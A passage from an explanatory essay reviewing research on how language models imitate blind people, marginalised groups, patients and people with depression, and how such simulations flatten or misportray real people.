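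The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who rarely mixed with blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. They read or listened to the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine, without being able to ask questions.

The researchers measured the judges' ability to tell the difference with a statistic called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). In its simplest form,

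d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of genuine descriptions that a judge calls genuine, F is the share of pretended descriptions that the judge calls genuine, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A judge who trusts nearly everybody has a high H but an equally high F, and so scores about 0, the same as a judge who guesses. For a judge who does not lean towards either answer, a score of 1 means being right about 69% of the time.

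| Judges | Telling real blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling real sighted people from blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.937 | 0.244 |
| Sighted specialists | 0.678 | 0.398 |
| Other sighted people | 0.441 | 0.668 |

Every score in the table is reliably better than guessing except the 0.244. Blind judges were significantly better than ordinary sighted judges at spotting sighted pretenders. The specialists, who had 13 years' experience on average, were not significantly better at this than sighted people who hardly knew anyone blind. So teaching blind people may involve less of the kind of conversation Collins has in mind than one would expect.

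In the right-hand column, sighted judges could often tell when a blind person was pretending to see, which conflicts with the earlier experiments. Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have been partly right, since sighted people can close their eyes but somebody blind from birth has never seen anything. The tasks also differed, though. Players in the original game answered specific questions, while these participants had to decide for themselves what a sighted person would think worth mentioning. In the left-hand column, judges may have relied partly on length, because real blind people's descriptions averaged 338 words and the sighted pretenders' only 184.

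Sighted judges also found the sighted pretenders' descriptions more convincing than blind judges did. A company that asks sighted staff whether a simulated blind man seems real is therefore more likely to accept a poor imitation than one that asks blind people.

### The lying game

Clifton (2004) argues in *Blind man's bluff and the Turing test* that passing as sighted in every test would not show that a blind person knew what seeing was like. Someone blind from birth would have to play what Clifton calls a "lying game", making the claims that sighted people make about their visual experiences without having had any. Asked about a sunset, they could describe the sky turning from orange to deep red and add that photographs never do it justice. Clifton concludes that a computer could similarly pass a conversational test without having any experiences.

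Clifton offers this as a plausible thought experiment. The 86% result supports it, while the road-crossing results suggest that the game is harder to win than Clifton supposed. But one successful player would be enough for the argument, because it would show that people can master talk about an experience they haven't had. Jackson's Mary could also play the game from her black-and-white room.

Collins can accept all of this, since his hypothesis is limited to what conversation can test. Together, the two arguments suggest that a model playing a blind man would pass a demanding test of interactional expertise if it convinced every blind judge, but that passing would not be evidence of experiential knowledge.

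### What blind people know about colour

Research on people who have been blind from birth suggests that they reason about how animals look rather than simply memorising what sighted people say, although the phrase "lying game" may imply otherwise. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had 20 such people compare and sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. They mostly agreed with sighted participants, except about colour. If they had learned by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from other things they know about it, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

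In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups reasoned similarly about colour. They thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had missed some facts that can be learned by rote, but they understood why things have the colours they do. In the terms used earlier, they had explanatory understanding of colour without experiential knowledge of it.

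Blind people's success in learning about sight shows that language can convey a good deal about a sense someone lacks. It is weaker evidence about language models, because blind people also have hearing, touch, a body and a lifetime of conversation to help them understand what they are told.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more directly in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They had models rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated on many scales, such as how pleasant the thing is, how much we experience it by smell, and how much we use our hands or feet to deal with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that do not depend on the senses or movement, less close on the senses, and least close on bodily actions. Models trained on images as well as text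 came closer to people on the visual scales.

Rating single words is very different from describing somebody's night, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, a model should write better about the insult in the benefits letter than about how a blind man finds his way around his kitchen. Training on images might not help much with the kitchen, because he doesn't find his way around it by sight.

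### Why Collins thinks reading is not enough

Because his theory gives so much weight to language, Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, describes his research programme as in one way a friend of the latest AI. But interactional expertise comes from conversation with members of a group, and he ranks what people learn by reading below it. A member of the public who reads the professional journals gains what he calls primary source knowledge, but cannot tell which papers the professionals take seriously, because the papers they ignore may look exactly like the rest.

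*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how Collins once sent some gravitational wave physicists a paper by a university professor that challenged the usual design of detectors. One of them remarked that the author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but none thought it worth following up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised the style of a familiar kind of crank. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking within small, closed groups, and that language models have no access to this talk. Blind people may have similar knowledge about which gadgets impress sighted journalists but end up unused.

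A model that cannot make these judgements depends on whatever text it has. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe papers on a topic in physics and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists then marked its answers and the ordinary version's out of 10. On whether a deeper law of physics could explain a certain constant of nature, the ordinary version got 6 and 10, and the altered version got 1 from both. The altered version's answers were just as fluent, and the researchers saw no reason to think that non-specialists would doubt them. The instructions made this result likely, but simulated people work in a similar way. A developer who bases a simulated blind man on leaflets by sighted charity workers will get the charity workers' view of blindness in a convincing first-person voice.

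Collins and Thorne also tested models on a puzzle that nobody had written about. In the well-known Monty Hall problem, one box contains a car and two contain goats. A contestant chooses a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the last box, which doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne moved the game to the aftermath of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 of the models they tested recommended switching, and none considered that the survivors might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers the researchers analysed raised that possibility. (The researchers had set aside another four people's answers, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original puzzle.)

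Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to become cleverer because people write down more of what they know, and that the intelligence "is in the humans". They expected models to solve the new puzzle within a year or two of people discussing it, so a later model's success would not count against their view. This makes the view hard to test with any one puzzle. They also say that models fail as soon as they are given new kinds of questions that nobody has written about. This claim is too strong for today's models, which have solved research problems that no person had solved. But the clearest successes are in fields with fixed rules, where Collins and Thorne already expected machines to contribute. These successes do less to weaken their argument about how people learn what a community takes seriously.

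### What models can learn from other people's conversations

Much of the text that models learn from is conversation. When a newly blind man asks on a web forum how to pour boiling water and six blind people disagree about the best method, their replies contain the kind of talk Collins values, including jokes, corrections and judgements about whose advice to trust. Collins and Thorne themselves count emails and text messages as continuing a conversation, at least between people who already know each other face to face.

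Some evidence also suggests that models can extract unspoken know-how from recorded talk. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment on replying to students' mistakes. Models put tutors' tacit knowledge into words, in one condition by drawing on the tutors' conversations, and GPT-4o then used these accounts to write replies. In two of the three conditions that used model-written accounts, the replies were significantly better than the experts' own. One GPT-4o reply based on the experts' description of their know-how merely restated the problem, and one written without such guidance gave away the answer. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a system that learns from recorded talk cannot acquire tacit knowledge. However, tutoring is a narrower skill than living as a blind person, and the best results came from conversations,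 as Collins would expect.

Budding (2025) gives a more theoretical reply in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, arguing that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. This is roughly knowledge of rules that a system never states but that causally affect its behaviour. Collins and Thorne, however, use the term for knowledge that belongs to a community. A model could meet Davies's definition and still have learned its rules about blindness from people outside the blind community.

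Reading a conversation also differs from taking part in one. When Collins misunderstood the physics, physicists corrected him. A model in training may read thousands of messages in which blind people correct one another, but none of them are correcting the model. Annotators do correct it later, when they rank its answers, but few of them are likely to be blind. Collins and Thorne's objection is to how present models learn. They allow that future models might do better, and can imagine placing one in a community of physicists, where it could pick up understanding from their talk much as Collins did.

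Sometimes there may be little language to learn from. Collins observes that soldiers are often reluctant to describe the worst of war to people who weren't there, while much of what the public hears about war is jingoistic. Criminal gangs and some cults do not let outsiders listen at all. A model also misses most of what people say aloud and never write down. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reject the assumption that data can capture everything that matters about language. Somebody in deep despair may write nothing for weeks, and the record of those weeks may consist of a doctor's notes and a sister's worried emails.

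Collins's theory and the best reply to it both lead to the prediction that a language model will portray a group well where its members wrote much of the text about it, and badly where outsiders wrote most of it. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's answers with what members say about themselves and with what outsiders say when imitating members, as Angelina Wang and colleagues have done. If the prediction is right, the blind claimant should sound most like a real blind man on subjects that blind people write about among themselves, such as screen readers, and most like a sighted person's idea of one on subjects they seldom write about.

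## How simulated members of marginalised groups differ from real ones

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares simulated members of 16 groups with real members and with outsiders imitating them, to look for two faults. A simulation misportrays a group if it resembles what outsiders say about the group more than what members say about themselves, and flattens the group if it makes members more alike than they are.

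### Members, imitators and models

The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The identities covered race, gender, age and disability, and included Black women, members of Generation Z, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as members of a group, while non-members answered as they thought a member would, like the pretenders in Collins's imitation games. The researchers also instructed four language models to speak from the perspective of such a person living in America. They collected 100 answers for each identity from each source.

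One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Two more asked for political opinions on subjects where existing polls showed the groups differing most. In annotation tasks, people and models also judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote one more positively. They answered everything in their own words.

Open-ended answers are hard to compare, so the researchers used six measures of similarity. Two counted shared words, and two used software that scores how close answers are in meaning. The last two compared positions on a five-point scale, such as how hard each answer made life sound. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about identity, and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows in how many of these the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' answers than to the members'.

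| Simulated person | Question about the identity (out of 24) | Political questions (out of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models also misportrayed members of Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48).

The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal, but this is not evidence that the models had learned the members' point of view. Identity, whether real or simulated, had little effect on people's or models' answers to these tasks, so members and imitators were hard to tell apart to begin with. Wang and colleagues think simulated people may be acceptable for some work of this kind, such as labelling data that would cost too much to label by hand.

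All six measures use the same answers, so the count of 18 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be. For many identities, members and imitators also did not differ significantly, so it matters less which of them a model resembles.

Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Another simulated answer assumed that such a person could not read statistics, although the blind claimant's phone would read him a table of figures just as it read him the letter. These answers resemble those of a sighted person told to answer as a blind man, because a blind man has no more reason than anybody else to bring up his eyesight when asked about immigration.

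The researchers ran these models in July and August 2023. Far stronger models have since replaced them, so the counts are out of date. But the researchers attributed the faults to how developers train models, and they expected the faults to last until that training changed.

### Why labels bring in outsiders' writing

Online text seldom states who its author is, so when a label like "blind person" appears, the writer is often describing somebody else. A blind man who asks a forum for blind people how to pour boiling water doesn't say that he is blind, because everyone there knows, but a journalist writing about him probably will. A persona prompt that contains the label makes the model continue the kind of text in which the label usually appears.

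This would explain why simulated White people were closer to the imitators in 23 of 24 comparisons on the identity question, the highest share in the table, although White people are not a marginalised group in America. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention being White because they see it as the norm, while other people do mention it. The result is similar for blind and non-binary people, but the suggested reason is that outsiders talk about them a great deal. The researchers did not check this hypothesis against the models' training data.

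Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the penalty a model receives in pre-training. For each word of a text, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model had given that word. They argue that this rewards models for producing the most likely answer instead of the full range of reasonable ones.

Over many texts, the average training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so a perfect model would give rare answers as often as people do. Real models fall short of this, and the penalty does little to make them learn about small groups. If one blind claimant in 100 is also deaf, a model that writes deafblind people badly is penalised for it on only one in 100 blind claimants' texts. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) says that later training on human feedback sharply reduces the variety of what models write, and makes them better assistants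 but worse simulators of people.

All four 2023 models gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. One of the other models was trained on a version of the data without moralising replies, and its answers were also less varied than people's, so safety training cannot be the only cause. Models playing non-binary people often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns. One real participant wrote "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns", which doesn't fit that complaint very well.

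Wang and colleagues also objected that labels essentialise people, meaning that they treat an identity as something fixed that explains whoever has it. When playing a Black woman, GPT-4 opened answers with "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", and when playing a White man, with "Hey buddy". Some developers use labels only to get a wider variety of ideas, for example about how a new app might cause harm, but the researchers found that labels are unnecessary for this. On most of the models, random descriptions of people, such as someone who has a cat named George, produced the widest range. On the remaining one, star signs and personality types did well.

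### Grateful disabled people

More recent models can make the people they simulate too cheerful. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) compared 1,080 simulated social media posts with 1,250 real ones. They told GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine having a disability, such as blindness, cerebral palsy or depression, and to write a post introducing themselves and, for instance, sharing the emotions they had felt that day. The real posts came from six Reddit forums, and they kept only those whose writers described themselves as disabled.

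A program that scores the tone of a text rated more than 96% of each model's posts as positive, but rated 53% of the real posts as negative. Another program found severe signs of depression in 20% of the real posts and moderate signs in a further 26%. It found no signs in GPT-4o-mini's posts, even those written in the role of a person with depression. Words that set the simulated posts apart included "grateful", "journey" and "inclusion", while those that set the real posts apart included "job", "pain", "doctor" and "denied".

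Part of this gap comes from the comparison itself. People often go to a forum because something has gone wrong, whereas being asked to introduce yourself encourages politeness. The program that scored tone also works largely by looking up words. But these different situations do not easily explain why a character meant to be depressed never seems so.

Disabled people have long objected to stories that use their lives to inspire everyone else, and Bombieri and colleagues see the same pattern in the simulated posts. The models may have learned it from outsiders who write such stories. Post-training meant to avoid negative stereotypes may also have made them cheerful. The researchers did not ask non-disabled people to imitate disabled ones, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a simulation of the blind claimant would lack the anger and tiredness that made him write.

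### Queer characters who talk about being queer

A portrayal can be misleading even when each detail is realistic. Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, told a model to play someone whose friend asks about plans for the holidays. As a cisgender (not transgender) man, it talked about having a small gathering because his parents were getting older. As a gay man, it complained that his aunt had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". The complaint about the aunt is realistic, but gay men also plan holidays around ageing parents.

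The current version of the study covers four models, one of them from 2026, in five settings: housing, medicine, work, letters of recommendation and everyday conversation. The prompts deliberately left the subject open. The researchers sorted the replies by topic and compared how often each topic came up using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of replies have the same proportions of topics and rises as the proportions differ. In every setting and with every model, the topics for queer characters differed significantly from those for characters with no label and from those for characters labelled straight or cisgender. Letters of recommendation shared many topics across the groups, so the models did not narrow their portrayal of queer lives equally in every setting.

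In medical conversations, queer patients kept returning to sexual health and gender transition, while other patients had a broader range of complaints. Ghosal and colleagues compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which doctors ask transgender patients about their gender during visits for something else.

The researchers also removed every identity word from 204 texts by each of two models and had three LGBTQ+ raters judge whether each text portrayed a queer person. They estimated that 38% of one model's texts about queer people and 74% of the other's still revealed that the person was queer, and raters recognised nearly all of those.

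These researchers found that models give queer characters narrower lives than other characters. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they did not collect answers from real queer people in the same situations, so they did not measure how much those lives differ from real ones. They accept that some differences between queer and other characters, such as more frequent discrimination at work, would be accurate.

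### Patients who are never confused

Hospitals give patients a written summary when they go home, and a patient who misunderstands it may miss a dose of medicine. A simulated patient could read the summary first and show where it is unclear. *Simulating the Patient's Perspective* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with summaries from intensive care, comparing simulated patients with real people of matching backgrounds. The version first submitted to a journal reported 88% accuracy when the prompts described patients by education. Accuracy was 97% for simulated men but 44% for simulated women.

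The journal version, published in 2026, is less favourable about education. According to *AI Personas Fail to Predict Real Patient Confusion* (Yesil, 2026), the researchers compared four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 99 people who answered ten questions about each summary. The models matched highly educated readers well but were worse at matching less-educated ones, even on basic comprehension. They also chose "I don't know" much less often than people did. The gap was widest for short but medically complex summaries, where a hospital would most want a warning. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they improved on some factual questions but still did not reproduce the range of human answers.

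To play a confused patient, a language model has to leave out knowledge that the patient lacks. It may instead project that knowledge onto him, much as thirsty people project their thirst onto lost hikers. The model has to predict which sentences will confuse the patient and how he will misunderstand them, and its own interpretation is little help if it interprets every sentence correctly.

### Digital twins

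All the simulated people so far had short descriptions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a Columbia University study published in Science Advances in 2026, tested whether much more detail would solve the problem. It used digital twins, which are simulated people modelled on particular individuals. The researchers started with 1,784 people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1, then put the people and their twins through 19 new sets of tests with a total of 164 outcomes.

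They scored accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − real answer| ÷ range of the scale

and averaged the results, so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is as wrong as possible. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) gives the scores for the full twins and for models that knew less about each person.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 |
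| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| (Random answers, for comparison) | 0.629 |

A model can reach a seemingly good score of about 0.75 without any information about individuals. Suppose half of a group answers 3 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 5. A model that predicts 4 for everybody is always off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 0.83.

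Correlation is a better test of whether the twins captured how people differ. It averaged 0.197 for the full twins and 0.145 for the models that had only demographic facts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Olivier Toubia, one of the researchers, compared it to the link between height and intelligence.

The twins' answers also varied less than those of their originals on 154 of the 164 outcomes, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *الذكاء الاصطناعي حاول صنع «نسخة رقمية» من الإنسان... فماذا حدث؟*. The twins leaned towards the typical views of people with the same age, education and income. They were too rational, giving correct answers where their originals made mistakes, and were more willing to let AI assess job applicants. According to InternetUA, they were most accurate for people with more education, higher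 incomes and moderate political and religious views. So even a method that starts from individuals rather than a group label is least accurate for some of the people surveys already tend to miss.

### How much the remedies recover

Names are a simple alternative to labels, because online text is more likely to include its author's name than the author's group. Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This usually brought answers for Black men and women closer to what real members of those groups said, but it didn't close the gap, and there were exceptions, such as Black men on one model. Names helped less with White men and women. They can't help with the blind claimant, since no name suggests that a person is blind.

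Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested names more widely, across five models and 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. They also varied how the prompt introduced the person. Some prompts said "You are a Hispanic woman", and others told the model to think of one. Others used an interview format, in which an interviewer asked about gender and race, an interviewee answered, and the model continued as the interviewee.

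The researchers counted words that the models used significantly more for one group than for White or male characters. Black characters repeatedly mentioned "resilience" and "strength", and characters who were not White mentioned "heritage" and "culture". Descriptions of non-binary characters contained the most such words and varied the least. Using names instead of direct labels reduced these words on every model, as did the interview format. With direct labels, some models also wrote as Hispanic people in Spanish or a mixture of languages, although the prompts were in English. One model did so in 98.8% of its self-descriptions when told to think of a Hispanic person, but in none when the same label was given in an interview.

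Fewer stereotypes did not always mean greater accuracy. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between the models' survey answers and those of real Americans. Lower is better, and random answers scored 0.25. For the best model, the interview format reduced the distance from about 0.14 to 0.12 when the interviewee stated a race and gender, but left it at about 0.14 when the interviewee gave only a name. This resembles the perspective-taking experiments, in which people stereotyped an old man less without learning anything about him.

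Larger models were not better at predicting how answers vary within a group. Two of the three largest did worse than random answers, and one of these, Llama-3.3-70B, put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer 88% of the time. It often predicted the answer most people in a group would give, but it responded as if everyone in the group agreed.

Raising the sampling temperature is a more direct attempt to undo flattening. The temperature setting, *T*, changes each word's probability from *p* to *p*^(1/*T*), and the software then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one word has a probability of 80% and its only rival has 20%, a temperature of 1.4 raises the rival to about 27%. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.4, its answers degenerated into invented words. Its vocabulary became as varied as people's only at that setting, and it was still less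 varied than they were by the other three measures. A higher temperature makes a model say unlikely things of every kind more often, so it does not favour the blind claimant with an unusual life over gibberish.

Simulations built from long interviews have been more accurate. Dahiya describes a study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people, much as in Gallup's trial. The simulations gave exactly the same answers as the real people 65.7% of the time. When the real people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so no simulation could be expected to do much better than that. Accuracy also varied less between groups when the simulations were based on interviews rather than demographic descriptions.

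The digital twins also had a great deal of information, but it hardly helped, possibly because they were tested on new experiments unlike the questions that the people they were modelled on had answered. Similarly, discussing half of a list of statements did not help the couples predict their partners' answers to the rest.

Dahiya proposes using many small models instead of asking one model to play everyone. Dahiya's system, Anacreon, groups public writing by how similar its authors are and trains a separate model on each of 400 groups. Each model learns from what similar people wrote, so developers never have to call anybody "a blind person". On the accuracy measure used for the digital twins, the median group scored 0.775, compared with 0.748 for the twins, though the worst of the 400 models did little better than guessing. The comparison with the twins is rough because the scores come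 from different people and different questions. Dahiya works for Semilattice, which built the system for a customer to simulate small-business owners who take card payments. The results don't show how well it would simulate blind claimants, who may also have left less public writing to learn from.

### Who finds the portrayals convincing

In the road-crossing study, sighted judges found sighted people's imitations of blind pedestrians more convincing than blind judges did. People outside a group may likewise find an AI's imitation of its members more convincing than the members do. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat program that teaches neurotypical people (those not autistic or otherwise neurodivergent) about autistic communication. Users chat with a character who is direct and takes language literally. If a user asks "Is there a way to do this?", the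 character may just say yes, and the program then explains how the user could have asked more clearly.

The researchers tried it with 12 neurotypical people aged 18 to 34 from a university. Most judged the portrayal of autism to be accurate, and the character's average rating for being natural and realistic was 5.5 out of 7. One participant called it "almost creepily realistic". Six had little to compare it with, since three reported no prior knowledge of autistic communication and three had heard of it but knew little. Another three reported deep knowledge or experience, including one with an autistic father and one with an autistic sibling.

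The portrayal may well have been accurate for some autistic people. An advisory board of autistic people vetted the scenarios and commented on the program throughout its development. But the participants' approval is evidence only that the portrayal was plausible, and Haroon and colleagues take it as a warning that people may readily accept false portrayals of disability too.

One participant thought the character's reading comprehension was slightly below average, a stereotype the program was meant to correct. Others doubted that a simple emoji would confuse an autistic person. The advisory board had already considered examples like these and explained that simple-looking things can be confusing in context. So neurotypical users can also reject a detail that autistic people recognise, as the caseworkers in the earlier example did when a blind claimant made a joke.

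A single literal-minded character will oversimplify autism, however well designed, because many autistic people are not especially literal. Participants noticed this and suggested adding more characters and links to autistic people's own accounts.

### Whether it matters who wrote the text

The result for White people supports the prediction that models portray a group best when its members wrote much of the text about it, but only if other people mention whiteness more than White people do. The benefit of names and interviews also supports the prediction, because a name often appears beside its owner's words and people in interviews mostly talk about themselves.

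The disability posts are harder to reconcile with the prediction. Blind people and people with depression have written at length on public forums about work, pain and doctors, and models learn from huge quantities of internet text. Yet the models in that study still wrote about gratitude. Members' own writing, even when available to a model, seems able to have little influence on a simulated member if a label in the prompt or the habits of the Assistant steer the output toward other themes.

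None of these researchers measured who had written the training text, so the prediction still needs a direct test. A developer might simulate a blind claimant more faithfully by leaving out the word "blind" and starting him in the middle of a forum discussion about benefit letters, where the other people already know he is blind.

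## How simulated people in distress differ from real ones

The claimant is in despair as well as blind, and researchers can measure quite exactly how closely simulated despair matches real despair. Clinics and health surveys have given the same short questionnaires to tens of thousands of people, so researchers can give them to simulated patients too and compare the answers. *The Average Patient* (2026) does this for 17 language models. Its main finding is the average-patient pattern, in which simulated patients report nearly every typical symptom at a middling level and differ little from one another. This flattening of symptoms resembles the flattening of identity groups.

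### Two people with the same score

Most of the evidence comes from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression. It asks how often each of nine symptoms has bothered the person over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. By convention, 5 to 9 is mild depression, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe.

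People with different symptoms can have the same total score. In this invented example, the blind claimant, another claimant and a third person who answers 2 to every question all score 18.

| Symptom | Blind claimant | Another claimant | Person who answers 2 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest in things | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Low mood | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sleep problems | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
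| Appetite problems | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Feeling like a failure | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Trouble concentrating | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Being slowed down or restless | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Thoughts of being better off dead | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **18** | **18** |

The two claimants differ by 3 points on each of six symptoms, which makes 18 points altogether. Two people who both answered 2 to everything would differ by 0. The researchers measured diversity by averaging this difference over pairs of respondents with the same total:

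D(t) = average of Σ |Xₖ − X′ₖ|

Here t is the total, and Xₖ and X′ₖ are the two respondents' answers about symptom k.

The researchers compared only people with the same total score because the total limits how much answers can vary. Everyone who scores 27, for example, has answered 3 to all nine questions, so their answers are identical. Models often give simulated patients high totals, so without this matching it would be hard to tell whether the patients were too alike or just too ill.

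### The information budget

A persona prompt in these experiments was usually one line, such as "You are a person living with moderately severe depression". If a model answers that prompt many times, the answers can differ only because the model picks some of them at random. If it answers several prompts, they can also differ because the prompts do. *The Average Patient* calls the limit that follows from this an information budget:

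H(X) ≤ I(P; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | P)

H is entropy, which measures variety in bits. A question with four possible answers has 2 bits of entropy if all are equally likely, and 0 if the answer is always the same. H(X) is the variety among completed questionnaires. I(P; X) is the information the answers share with the prompts, which cannot exceed the information in the prompts. The last term is the sum of the randomness in each answer once the prompt is fixed.

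A prompt that names one of four severities carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Any other variety has to come from randomness in individual answers. The models' answers averaged only 0.29 to 0.73 bits per question, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real respondents with the same totals. Over nine questions, this limits a model to the equivalent of 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets per prompt. The same calculation gives about 1,300 to 12,500 for real people.

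The researchers hypothesised that the models' answers were so concentrated because of how little the models were told. If a model is told only that somebody has moderate depression, it may answer each question at the level that seems typical of moderate depression. It would then answer mostly 1 for a mild case, 2 for a moderate one and 3 for a severe one, giving totals of 9, 18 and 27. But a total of 18 is well above the moderate band, because real people with moderate depression usually don't have every symptom on most days.

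The models' median totals were 12 for mild depression, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe. These fit the prediction fairly well except in the mild case. The models may have treated "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually goes with a score of at least 10, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the prompt described only a mild effect on daily life and did not mention depression, both models tested still scored above the mild band at least 94% of the time.

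### How alike the simulated patients were

For the PHQ-9, the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 41,714 adults in an American national health survey. Among people with totals from 15 to 24, two real respondents differed by an average of 7.35 points, compared with 0.83 to 2.43 points for two answer sheets from the same model. Real people with these totals answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models did so for 0–4.5%. Almost every simulated patient had all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with about half of real people with the same totals.

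The researchers repeated the comparison with seven more questionnaires on problems such as anxiety, obsessions and eating disorders. Wherever they had enough data to measure variation, simulated patients varied less than real respondents with the same total scores, by a factor of 1.5 to 11.

Most of the survey respondents were not psychiatric patients, but people with diagnosed depression also seem to report every symptom only rarely. Of 2,359 older adults entering a depression trial in rural China, 2.5% reported all nine symptoms, compared with 5% of survey respondents with the same total scores.

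Models also underreport atypical symptoms. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, they reported fainting 21% of the time, compared with 76% for real respondents with the same total scores. Simulated patients therefore have too many of the symptoms commonly associated with a condition and too few of the others.

The models partly captured which symptoms go together. For 11 of the 17 models, the relationships between symptoms resembled those in real people more than they would have if the model had chosen each answer separately. But the resemblance was weaker than between two samples of real people. For example, among real people with the same total score, those who sleep badly also tend to be more tired, but this link was almost absent in the simulated patients. Adding random changes until the models' answers varied as much as people's removed most of the resemblance.

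### Larger models, reasoning and longer descriptions

Larger models did not reliably give more varied answers. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the smallest model's answer sheets differed by 2.32 points on average, the middle one's by 1.86 and the largest one's by 0.88. In the GPT-4o family, the larger model was more varied. Much stronger models now exist than the 17 tested, so the exact scores may be out of date, but these results give no reason to assume that greater ability removes the pattern.

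Some models matched their assigned severity much better when they reasoned before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave a total score in the right severity band 52% of the time with minimal reasoning and at least 98% of the time with more. But the extra reasoning did not make its combination of symptoms more like a real person's. At totals from 15 to 24, it still reported all nine symptoms on about nine in ten answer sheets, compared with about one in five for real respondents in that range.

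The researchers also tried changing the prompt. The table gives the median variation across seven models, as a percentage of the variation among real people with the same totals.

| What the prompt contained | Variation (real people = 100%) |
|---|---|
| A severity label | 16% |
| The label and a short biography | 23% |
| The label and a reminder that people differ | 29% |
| A target total instead of a label | 35% |
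| Five real people's answer sheets as examples | 48% |
| A long description of a patient, written with psychologists | 41% |
| A client's intake form for counselling | 39% |
| The intake form and notes on the client's way of thinking | 37% |

The reminder included the instruction "Answer as one specific person, not as an average", but the models mostly failed to do this. The biographies gave a name, age, occupation and source of stress, but did not mention symptoms. A model that understood how a bus mechanic's despair after losing his sight might differ from a student's before an exam could have used these details to decide which symptoms each would have, but the models' answers reflected little of the information.

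The intake forms are stronger evidence for the same point. The 400 forms carried up to log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently. But only 43% to 68% of each model's answer sheets were distinct, compared with 97% or 98% for real people with the same totals.

Simulated patients varied more when the prompt gave their symptoms rather than only a severity. The researchers had models play patients in interviews with one fixed question for each symptom on the PHQ-9, and another model then filled in the questionnaire from the transcript. When the prompt named only a severity, at least 97.5% of each model's patients came across as having all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. The researchers then gave five of the models a real survey respondent's answers as private background, which restored between half and two thirds of the variation in the original answers.

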